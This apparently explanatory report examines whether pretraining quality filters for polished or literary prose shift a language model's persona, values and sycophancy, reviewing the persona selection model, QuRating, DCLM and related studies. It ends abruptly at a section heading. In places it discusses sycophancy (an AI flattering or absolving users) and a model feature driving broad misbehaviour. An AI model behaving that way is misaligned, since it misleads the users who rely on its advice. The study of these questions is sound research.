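# Does selecting polished and literary text for pretraining shape a language model's persona and values?

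## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on models of this kind. Developers train these models on only some of the text they can collect, and many select it with a quality filter, a rule or model that scores each document. The score determines whether the document enters the training data, or how often. Developers usually filter text to make the model more capable. Researchers have tried filters that favor educational value, density of facts and beauty of style.

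Such a filter may also change the model's character. Judges, novelists and forum posters differ in what they care about and how they treat a reader. Training on more text from one group and less from another could change the model's tone and moral outlook, or make it flatter its users more. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify the definition of quality filters as one place where developers' values implicitly enter a model. It is an empirical question whether a preference for good prose enters this way and whether it affects the model's character.

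### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. The developer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to shrink one sum over the whole body of text:

−log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

During pretraining, a token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total loss, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. The loss has no term for truth, kindness or usefulness. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents of almost any kind.

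Many developers follow the main pretraining run with midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. The last stage is post-training, in which the developer turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, people's or models' preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain a model often take an existing one and give it continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a chosen body of text.

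Character matters to text prediction because documents have authors. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* illustrates this with three unfinished texts: a happy review of a moisturiser, a rambling lower-case post about which *Lord of the Rings* film is best, and a notice that Tuesday's board meeting has moved to Thursday. Anyone asked to continue them would picture three different people and write accordingly. A model trained to predict the next word predicts better if it does something similar. Fiction has characters as well as an author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants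 and knows, and of what the implied author intends.

It is less certain how much a model learns about the writers themselves, since it can pick up how a class of writers sounded on paper without picking up much else about them. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, warns that modelling texts may not produce a model of the minds that wrote them. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) worked with a model pretrained only on text from before 1930, and they caution that talking to it does not establish what people of that time believed.

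### The persona selection model

The best-known account of how pretraining text could shape an assistant's character comes from Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

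The formal statement in *The persona selection model* borrows from probability theory. A pretrained model holds a distribution over personas, and each post-training example serves as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. In symbols:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(example | persona) × P(persona)

Training on an example answer makes the personas that would probably have given it more likely and the rest less likely. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the Assistant can differ from one conversation to the next.

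Text selection would act through the last factor, P(persona). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the only candidates are a candid adviser and a flatterer, and that one choice of pretraining text makes them equally likely while another makes the flatterer four times as likely. A post-training example in which the Assistant repairs a piece of code is equally probable from both candidates, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An example in which it tells a user that a business plan has a flaw might be twice as probable from the candid adviser, which halves the flatterer's odds. After ten such examples, the flatterer's odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 256, and the original difference hardly matters. If the account is right, the choice of pretraining text should most affect traits that post-training seldom exercises.

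Marks and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence. After researchers trained models to use archaic names for birds, the models answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. The training had probably shifted the models' picture of who was speaking, since bird names have no obvious connection to the number of states. In one OpenAI model, an internal feature that drives broad misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

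Other findings fit the persona account less well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a human flips a coin to decide which task to give the Assistant, a harmless one for heads or a poisoning plot for tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though the human was the one speaking. The base model stayed near even odds across many variants. Post-training had changed the model's predictions for the human's words as well as the Assistant's, so Marks and colleagues judge that it is too strong to describe post-training strictly as updating. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and think much heavier post-training might weaken the account.

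The theory is also about characters and authors, not the beauty of sentences. It predicts that polish has an effect only to the extent that polished prose is written by, or depicts, different people than other prose. Even then, a model could learn that a certain kind of person writes elegant essays without inferring that the Assistant is that kind of person.

### Four things that "literary quality" can mean

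"Polished and literary text" can mean very different kinds of writing. *QuRating* (2024), a project on selecting training data, judged style by having a language model compare two excerpts and choose the one with "a more polished and beautiful writing style". To check those judgments, the researchers gathered examples of high style: 11 featured Wikipedia articles, 10 books of fiction, 8 academic papers, 6 famous speeches, 3 Supreme Court decisions and 2 texts by Shakespeare. All of these may be well written, but a model trained on the fiction would learn from very different material than a model trained on the Wikipedia articles.

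The question involves at least four properties of text. Polish is the care and grace of the sentences. Fiction is a genre, and much of it is clumsily written. Register is the variety of language that goes with a situation, such as narrative, opinion, instructions or encyclopedia prose. Some registers are formal or prestigious even when the writing is poor, as in many insurance policies. Moral content is what people do in the text and how the text presents it.

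Two sentences from an imaginary novel can match in genre, register and polish but differ in moral content. In one, a woman returns a man's wallet: "She had the wallet back in his coat before he missed it, and was gone before he could thank her." In the other, she steals it: "She had the wallet out of his coat before he missed it, and was gone before he could turn." A forum post that reads "found some guys wallet n gave it back lol he didnt even notice" shares its moral content with the first sentence and almost nothing else. A filter for style would keep both sentences from the novel and drop the post.

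People have little trouble judging such properties separately, at least when one of them is grammar. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, took 17 sentences about good and bad acts and wrote versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. Human raters scored them for grammar and morality from −10 to +10. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" scored 8.88 for grammar and 9.05 for morality. An ungrammatical version, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes", scored −7.00 for grammar and 8.66 for morality. A grammatical sentence about selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients scored 8.21 for grammar and −8.14 for morality. Across the whole set, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

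Several open-weight language models did worse. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. The effect ran mainly in one direction, as the models' moral ratings stayed close to people's but their grammar ratings fell when a sentence described a wicked act. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested did not mix grammar with morality in this way. Grammar is only a small part of style, but the result matters for any filter that relies on a model's judgment, because a score for writing quality could partly reflect the morality of the behaviour described. It is therefore best to use "literary quality" only for polish and beauty of style, as rated by a human or model judge, and to name genre, register and moral content separately.

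### How researchers measure character and values

In this report, a persona is a stable pattern of behaviour, tone and apparent attitudes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that a person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. A change in tone alone is therefore weak evidence of a change in persona. "Values" means whatever a model's choices and judgments consistently favour, whether or not the model has an inner life.

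Personality questionnaires are the most common instrument. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted the Big Five, psychology's standard set of traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), into a multiple-choice test called the Machine Personality Inventory. An item in this style reads "You love to help others", and the model picks how accurately the statement describes it. Each trait is scored from 1 to 5.

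The test collects self-descriptions, and a model can describe itself as helpful and then behave otherwise. Its scores can also be hard to distinguish from random answers. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, gave about a thousand such items to the base model Llama-3-8B. Its average on every trait fell between 3.07 and 3.33, with a standard deviation across items between 1.32 and 1.44. Choosing each answer at random from 1 to 5 would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The model may have had definite answers that offset one another, but averages like these do not show a personality. If the items split evenly among the traits, chance alone would also shift each average by about 0.1, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a model's measured traits shift to match personalities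 present in the conversation, and that models struggle to keep up a persona over a long exchange.

In a moral word-preference test, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and compares the probabilities of "justified" and "wrong" as the next word. The test doesn't rely on the model describing itself, and it works on base models, which complete text more readily than they answer questions.

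It is harder to say what the comparison measures. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined the internals of 14 open-weight models as they completed phrases about morality, prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The study located the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that influence the moral answer. Those heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for the other standards, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Many of the internal features that seemed to mark moral content responded mostly to the word "morally". The models could still tell the standards apart, and 81 to 92% of the time they named the one that human annotators had chosen.

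If a model is more inclined to answer "wrong" after training on polished prose, it may have become stricter about moral matters such as theft, or stricter about everything, including manners and taste. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by testing items on manners and taste alongside the moral ones, and by removing the cue word. Yakura and colleagues used a looser format, in which the model judges a contested situation as good, bad or neither.

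Word preferences are also weak evidence of conduct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases, and on models that adjust their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

That last habit is close to sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or absolving a user when accuracy or good advice calls for something else. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks by Perez and colleagues. In a typical item from this kind of benchmark, a user gives a short biography, such as being a lifelong conservative from a small town in Texas, and then asks whether the government should do more or less. Researchers count how often the model's choice matches the politics of the biography.

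Such items cover one narrow form of sycophancy. Many have no correct answer, and none involves a user who has treated a friend badly and wants to be told they did nothing wrong. The items are also ambiguous for base models, because a model that predicts a conservative answer after a conservative biography may be continuing the text as if the same person were still speaking, which is good prediction rather than sycophancy.

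### The chain from score to assistant

A filter can affect an assistant's character through four steps, and the effect can fail at any of them. First, the filter scores each document, and the score may not track the property its designers intended. Second, the score determines which documents are kept and in what proportions. If plenty of every kind of writing remains, little has changed. Third, the model learns dispositions from the remaining text. It might learn only to write in a certain style on request, or it might take on traits of the people in the text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the latter possibility by training models on stories and looking for the characters' traits in the Assistant. Fourth, later training may keep, weaken or hide what the model learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that internal directions linked to traits form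 early in pretraining and still steer the post-trained model.

Most studies cover one or two of these steps. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose their texts by source and used continued pretraining, so they studied what a model learns from a body of text but did not examine filters.

A direct test would be a data ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models on data differing in one respect. Researchers would pretrain two models on text matched for topic, genre, register and moral content, with more polished prose in one set than in the other. They would measure persona, values and sycophancy before and after giving both models the same post-training. A brief search of arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found no experiment that filters pretraining data by literary quality alone and then measures persona. A longer search might find one, and developers may have run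 such tests without publishing them.

The most closely related studies filter text by subject. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI from the pretraining data, added stories of well-behaved AI, and tested the resulting models for the Big Five traits and for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Once the stories were added, filtering made little further difference to either set of scores. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that filtering out harmful content consistently made its models less safe. Removing a kind of text can evidently have effects that its subject matter doesn't suggest, which is one reason to be wary of guessing what a filter for style would do.

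## How quality filters score prose

The usual source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is menus, shop listings, spam and repeated boilerplate. The simplest filters are hand-written rules, such as one that removes text without closing punctuation. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open training corpus that the Allen Institute for AI filtered with rules of this kind. The rules did not visibly change how closely the text resembled Wikipedia. A separate tool that sorted pages by this resemblance placed 21.9% in the high group, 28.5% in the middle and 49.6% in the low one, both before and after filtering.

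Developers score the quality of pretraining text in two main ways. They train a classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted collection, or they have a language model judge documents against a written criterion.

### Filters that learn from a trusted set

A quality filter can use a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, to estimate how likely a page is to belong with trusted text rather than with ordinary web pages. That estimate, a number between 0 and 1, is the page's quality score. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data this way, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes. The trusted set combined Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The ordinary pages came from raw Common Crawl.

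OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces values near zero and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. With the setting OpenAI chose (α = 9), the chance of keeping a page with score s is

P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

A page with a score of 1 always survives. The chance of survival is 42% at a score of 0.9, about 3% at 0.5, and about one in 500 at 0. OpenAI deliberately let through some text unlike the trusted set. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same rule with its own classifier and listed how much text survives at each setting of α. An α of 9 would have kept 6% of its pages, but it used an α of 3, which keeps 24%.

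*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) rebuilt a filter of this type and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text filtered at different strengths. Very aggressive filtering could make the models worse, perhaps because the filter's score only approximates quality and becomes less reliable at extreme settings.

The classifier can score text without modeling much of its meaning. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) replicated GPT-3's filter as a simple statistical model of words and short word sequences to study how it treats American school newspapers. The replica distinguished trusted text from ordinary pages with 91.7% accuracy. A filter of this kind can pick up the vocabulary and phrasing of books and encyclopedias, but it cannot track an argument or a plot.

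GPT-3's filter gave some advantage to bookish prose because its trusted set included books. Later open pipelines have moved away from this. *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, is a benchmark for comparing training datasets. DCLM tested Wikipedia, an open imitation of WebText, and books as trusted text, including a mixture close to GPT-3's, but adopted two other sources. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions with model-written answers. The other is a set of questions and their highest-voted replies from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this choice favours instruction and question-and-answer text over encyclopedia or book prose. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried the same two sources for its own filter.

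DCLM's filter therefore favours pages that read like a helpful reply to a question, and a fine short story may score badly. If the persona selection account is right, such a filter should make patient explainers more prominent among the personas a model learns, and novelists less prominent. That would move the base model towards the Assistant's usual voice before post-training begins.

### What trusted-set filters keep

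It is natural to assume that a filter trained on a trusted set selects text resembling that set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, tested this assumption at Apple and found that it often fails. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the probabilities of such a page in the trusted set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that how-to articles make up 1% of both collections, while physics derivations make up 0.2% of the trusted set and 0.01% of the web. A how-to article scores 0.5 and a derivation scores 0.95, although the trusted set has five times as many how-to articles. A strict filter would keep the derivations and throw out the how-to articles.

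Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several trusted sets. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science, but did not reliably help them predict the trusted text. When the trusted set was model-written answers or scientific writing, models trained with the strictest filters predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did. The researchers also divided the scientific set into ten groups by the scores the filter's classifier gave the texts. As the filter became stricter, the models' predictions improved only on the high-scoring groups and became much worse on the lowest.

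An earlier version of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026) concludes that quality filtering "is about removing the 'bad', not imitating the 'good'". The 2026 version adds that training on the filtered web pages can give better results than training on the trusted set itself, even when the trusted set is large enough to train on.

The same researchers also made damaged datasets by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on less damaged text usually did better even at predicting the more damaged text. Models trained on text with higher classifier scores did not generally do better on text with lower scores. The two results should have been similar if the classifiers removed only garbage. The researchers suggest that the scores track similarity of style or subject, and one of their classifiers had simply learned to score short documents higher. These filters probably discard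 some good writing of a different kind.

Predicting a model's character from its developer's list of trusted sources is therefore risky. If the trusted set included novels, the filter would give higher scores to text with the features that separate novels from web pages. Those features could be dialogue and description, or the absence of prices and links. None of Apple's trusted sets was fiction, so these experiments don't show which.

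### Filters that ask a model to judge

The other design starts from a written criterion, such as educational value. A large language model grades a sample of pages against it. A much smaller model learns to reproduce those grades and applies them to the whole corpus, because running the large model on every page would cost too much. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset whose developers had Llama 3 70B grade pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes the same approach for a small German model, with a model from the French company Mistral as the judge. Pages that fell a little short were then rephrased to raise their quality.

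A quality filter can favor a style even when its criteria don't mention style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two Nvidia educational filters rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages that had originally scored 2 or less reached a passing mark of 3 after the rewrite. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas, including books and literature.

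Some of the increase may have come from tidying, since a model asked to reformat a messy page is likely to drop stray menus and broken sentences. But the result still suggests that filters for educational value favour the neutral, well-ordered exposition of an encyclopedia, which is polished in a different way from a novel.

The small models inherit part of this from the judge. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had human raters score 100 documents using the same grading instructions, and the raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. The sample came from documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

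### QuRating's test of beautiful prose

*QuRating* is the most useful study here because it treated style as a separate criterion. The Princeton researchers chose four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. When they tested wordings for style, they found that "beautiful" favoured literary writing and "polished" favoured academic writing, so the phrase they adopted favours both.

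GPT-3.5 judged the texts, and it was more reliable when comparing two than when grading one at a time. In one check, the researchers ranked ten documents by style. They put the opening of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *This Side of Paradise* first, the abstract of a paper on gene editing second, and a string of random characters last. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the ranking from GPT-3.5 scored 0.79 against theirs when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10.

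For each quality, GPT-3.5 compared about 250,000 pairs of excerpts, each up to 512 tokens long. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because the model tended to favour the text in a certain position, and they collected 20 answers to estimate its confidence. Content filters at OpenAI and Microsoft blocked a small share of the requests, so the judgments probably under-represent the most offensive text.

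The researchers also compared GPT-3.5's choices with their own on clear cases and found 97.6% agreement for style. The test was easy because the examples of bad style were customer reviews, spam, tables and lists, so GPT-3.5 could have passed by telling continuous prose from clutter. The high agreement is weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 can tell a graceful essay from a competent one.

The next step was to turn comparisons into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating systems used in chess, gives each text a number s such that

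P(judge prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

If two texts have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A text rated one point higher has a 73% chance, and one rated two points higher has an 88% chance. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict ratings that fit GPT-3.5's choices. On new comparisons where GPT-3.5 had been fairly confident, the model's style ratings agreed with GPT-3.5's choices 94.5% of the time. The researchers then used the model to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

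GPT-3.5's judgments of the four qualities were correlated, mostly between 0.45 and 0.55, although the correlation between style and required expertise was only 0.29. Filtering for educational value will therefore tend to raise the average style rating too, and vice versa.

#### From ratings to a training set

QuRating draws documents at random, with a probability that rises with the rating:

p(d) ∝ exp(s/τ)

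The researchers first rescaled the ratings so that one point equals one standard deviation. The temperature τ sets how strict the selection is. As τ approaches zero, only the top-rated documents are kept, and as τ grows very large, the selection becomes random.

Suppose that 10% of pages score two points above all the others. At τ = 2, each of these pages is exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any other page, so they go from 10% of the pool to about 23% of the sample. At τ = 1, the factor is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 and their share rises to about 45%. These figures assume a small sample from a very large pool. QuRating took 30 billion tokens from 260 billion and never drew the same document twice, so the high-scoring pages would start to run out and the shares would be closer to 22% and 39%. Taking only the top-rated 30 billion tokens would raise the share to 87%.

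This rule has a close connection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use in post-training to make models give answers that people prefer. In RLHF, a model p earns a reward for what it writes and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model p_ref. With the style rating as the reward, training tries to maximise the average of

s(d) − τ · log( p(d) / p_ref(d) )

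over the documents d that the model writes. The τ here is the weight on staying close to the reference. The best possible solution is

p*(d) = p_ref(d) · exp(s(d)/τ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put p* into the expression above. The average becomes τ · log Z minus τ times a measure of the distance between p and p*, and it is highest when that distance is zero.

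Each document appears in the selected training data in proportion to its original frequency times exp(s/τ). The same formula describes the output of a model that first learns from randomly chosen documents and then goes through reinforcement learning towards more beautiful ones. A model that learned the selected data perfectly would therefore match it. The equivalence is approximate because it assumes a very large corpus and a model that fits its data closely. Two real models trained in these ways could still behave differently on unfamiliar input. The reward depends only on the document and not on any user, so it does not directly favour honesty or flattery towards anyone.

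The formula gives a rough estimate of how far such a filter could shift a model's personas, if the model's expectations about who is writing follow the proportions in its data. If flatterers' pages all scored one standard deviation higher for style than candid advisers' pages, selection at τ = 2 would multiply the odds of a flatterer by exp(0.5), or about 1.6. To make flatterers four times as likely, as in the earlier invented example, their pages would have to score 2.8 standard deviations higher, which is a very large gap for two groups of ordinary writers. Mild selection for style should therefore shift the personas only a little unless style and character are much more closely linked than seems likely, while strict selection could shift them much more.

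#### What selecting for style did

The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 30 billion tokens for each selection method. They measured perplexity on held-out text, where a value of 9 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens. They also tested the models on ten tasks in reading comprehension, common sense and world knowledge.

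| Text selected by QuRating | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| High writing style, τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0 |
| High writing style, top-rated only | 10.53 | 43.4 |
| Low writing style, τ = 2 | 8.96 | 45.1 |
| High required expertise, τ = 2 | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Many facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.2 |
| High educational value, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7 |
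| Random, 50% more text | 8.46 | 46.8 |

Selecting 30 billion training tokens for writing style gave the best perplexity by a small margin but hardly changed the task scores. Favouring badly written text at the same sampling temperature did just as well on the tasks. Educational value was the best selection criterion, roughly matching the results of training on 50% more randomly selected text. Taking only the documents rated highest for style worsened both perplexity and task scores.

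Selecting for style slightly changed how well the model predicted different kinds of writing. The averages hide this effect, which matters more for a model's character. On held-out books, perplexity fell from 12.04 with random text to 11.70 with stylish text, and rose to 12.27 with unstylish text. On one collection of ordinary web pages the pattern reversed, with 11.66 for random, 11.74 for stylish and 11.52 for unstylish text. The researchers did not test whether the model's tone or values also changed.

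The researchers also lightly post-trained the models on 10,000 example conversations and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the model trained on randomly selected text. The model trained on educational text won 57.3% of the comparisons. None of the others had a clear advantage, including the model trained on stylish text.

All of the selected datasets kept the same proportions of each source as the full corpus, with books at 6.2%, Wikipedia at 3.0% and general web pages at about 76%. Selecting for style therefore meant choosing the better-written books and the better-written web pages. It did not increase the share of books, even though books as a group had high style ratings. The subject matter within a source could still shift. Web pages about books and authors tended to score well, and the ratings favoured code files with comments and documentation.

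Two later studies used QuRating's ratings on a larger version of the same corpus, also with 1.3-billion-parameter models, and got different results for style. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit from selecting for style. Its model scored 45.83 with text selected for style, 43.78 with random text and 46.16 with educational text. *FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit. Style selection and random selection both scored 47.5, selection for educational value scored 47.6, and selection for facts and trivia scored highest at 48.1. The studies used different tasks and amounts of text, so scores can be compared only within each study.

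Zhuang and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine 25 measures of quality. They trained hundreds of very small models on text chosen with different weightings and used the results to predict which weighting would give the lowest loss. Educational value received the highest weight, 5.64%, while writing style received 0.05%. Style did well on its own but received little weight here, probably because the style ratings partly measure things that other scores capture better, such as clean formatting and complete sentences. Once a filter accounts for those, a developer who wants a more capable model has almost no reason to select for style as well.

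### What developers select for now

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scored web pages with ten classifiers from four well-known open pipelines. Six target quality for pretraining, including educational value and information content, and four recognise science, education, technology and medicine as topics. None classifies style. The study uses "quality" to mean predicted usefulness for pretraining, and warns that this is only a proxy for benchmark performance.

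Some pipelines try to judge text by more than its style. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains its classifier to reject certain pages that an earlier classifier scored just above the middle. Many of these pages are fluent but of little use, such as repetitive instructions, so using them as bad examples forces the classifier to rely on more than fluency. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), a language model uses a written definition of quality to find problems in training text. Under that definition, good text is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. The definition mentions style only to call for variety, which is close to the opposite of preferring one polished style.

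Quality scores can also determine how often a page appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of models, sorts web pages by topic and ranks them by quality within each topic. It drops the bottom 40% and repeats the best pages up to seven times.

Repeating the pages a filter scores highly increases the filter's effect on training. Under Olmo 3's scheme, a page in the best tier can have seven times the influence of a page that appears once. Ranking pages within topics limits the side effects, because each page is compared only with others on the same topic, such as science or literature.

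Some developers also treat certain subjects differently. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model built for coding, reasoning and agentic work. The company trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens of curated text and used field-specific methods to preserve valuable material in science, mathematics and code.

Open pipelines therefore select mainly for educational value, information, and resemblance to helpful answers. Any polish they select for is a byproduct of those qualities, and is the kind found in a reference work or a good explanation. Many companies keep their training data secret, as Zhuang and colleagues note, so one of them could be selecting for literary quality without outsiders knowing. Public evidence offers little reason to do so, unless the company values good writing as an end in itself.

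### When unfiltered text wins

Filtering may matter less as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the text, one against repetition kept 45.3%, and one requiring a few common English words kept 50.4%. A full set of rules kept 13%, and DCLM's complete pipeline, including its classifier, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes.

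Small models did best with filtered text, but once models reached 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, they did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The researchers tested how well the models predicted three collections of relatively clean text, including FineWeb-Edu, so unfiltered web text helped them predict the kind of writing that filters are meant to favour. When the researchers added web pages with their words in random order, twice as much text as the original sample, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did slightly better than without them. They suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of the network that do not interfere with what it learns from good text.

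If that is right, a large model might also keep the voices of spammers and careless posters separate from its Assistant voice, and removing their text would change its character less than one might expect. This is a guess from results about prediction, since Mohri and colleagues did not test their models' behaviour or post-train them.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would start to beat the rule-based version at around 10^30 operations of training compute. They estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that these will reach 10^29 by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limit.

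Developers who run short of good text can also repeat it. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can work better than a single pass over the larger, more loosely filtered set that contains it, even when that set is ten times the size, if the developer adjusts the training method. The two studies are compatible, because Mohri and colleagues let their models make many passes over the unfiltered text too. The choice between repeating filtered text and training on everything matters for a model's character, because ten passes would give the model ten times the exposure to the writers a filter favours, while training on everything would mix them in with everyone else on the web.

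## Whose writing quality filters keep

Filtering pretraining text for quality changes whose writing a model learns from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* describes the choice of which text to keep as a language ideology, a sociolinguistic term for the often unspoken beliefs by which people rank some ways of using language above others. On this view, a developer who uses Wikipedia, books and news as trusted text treats their writers' English as the standard.

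The people who write or select text treated as high quality are an unusual group. Wikipedia has never closed the gender gap among its editors. OpenAI built WebText from links on Reddit, where 71% of users in 2016 were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news outlets.

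There is good evidence that quality filters skew the sample of writers, but much weaker evidence on whether that skew changes a model's character.

### School newspapers

To compare communities fairly, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* uses the same kind of writing from many places. Its data are 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. The study scored each article with its own replica of GPT-3's filter and matched the schools to census data for their area.

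For 968 of the schools, they estimated how a newspaper's average score varied with each local factor when the others stayed the same. Scores were higher at large schools, in urban areas, and in places with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect was small. Scores were one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. They were about 7 points higher in an entirely urban county than in an entirely rural one.

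However, the effects add up. A rural school might have 400 students, in an area where homes cost $100,000 and 20% of adults have degrees, while an urban school might have 1,600 students, in an area where homes cost $400,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The estimates imply that their newspapers' scores would differ by about 0.12. GPT-3's sampling rule is nearly twice as likely to keep an article that scores 0.35 as one that scores 0.23, although it discards about 99% of both.

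These factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the estimates did not control for topic, which strongly affects this filter's scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5. Newspapers in wealthy areas may therefore have scored better because their students wrote longer articles about politics, rather than because the filter penalised other students' English.

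The researchers also compared the filter with three human standards of quality:

- **Accuracy.** They scored 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference.
- **Exam marks.** They scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12, and the essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience.
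- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than novels and nonfiction. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

The filter seems to reward long, impersonal prose on public subjects. Prizes have their own biases (84% of Pulitzer winners between 1918 and 2016 were men), but if a filter ranks prize-winning poetry below fan fiction, it is not selecting for literary quality in any usual sense, even though a third of its trusted text came from books.

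### Who the authors of web pages say they are

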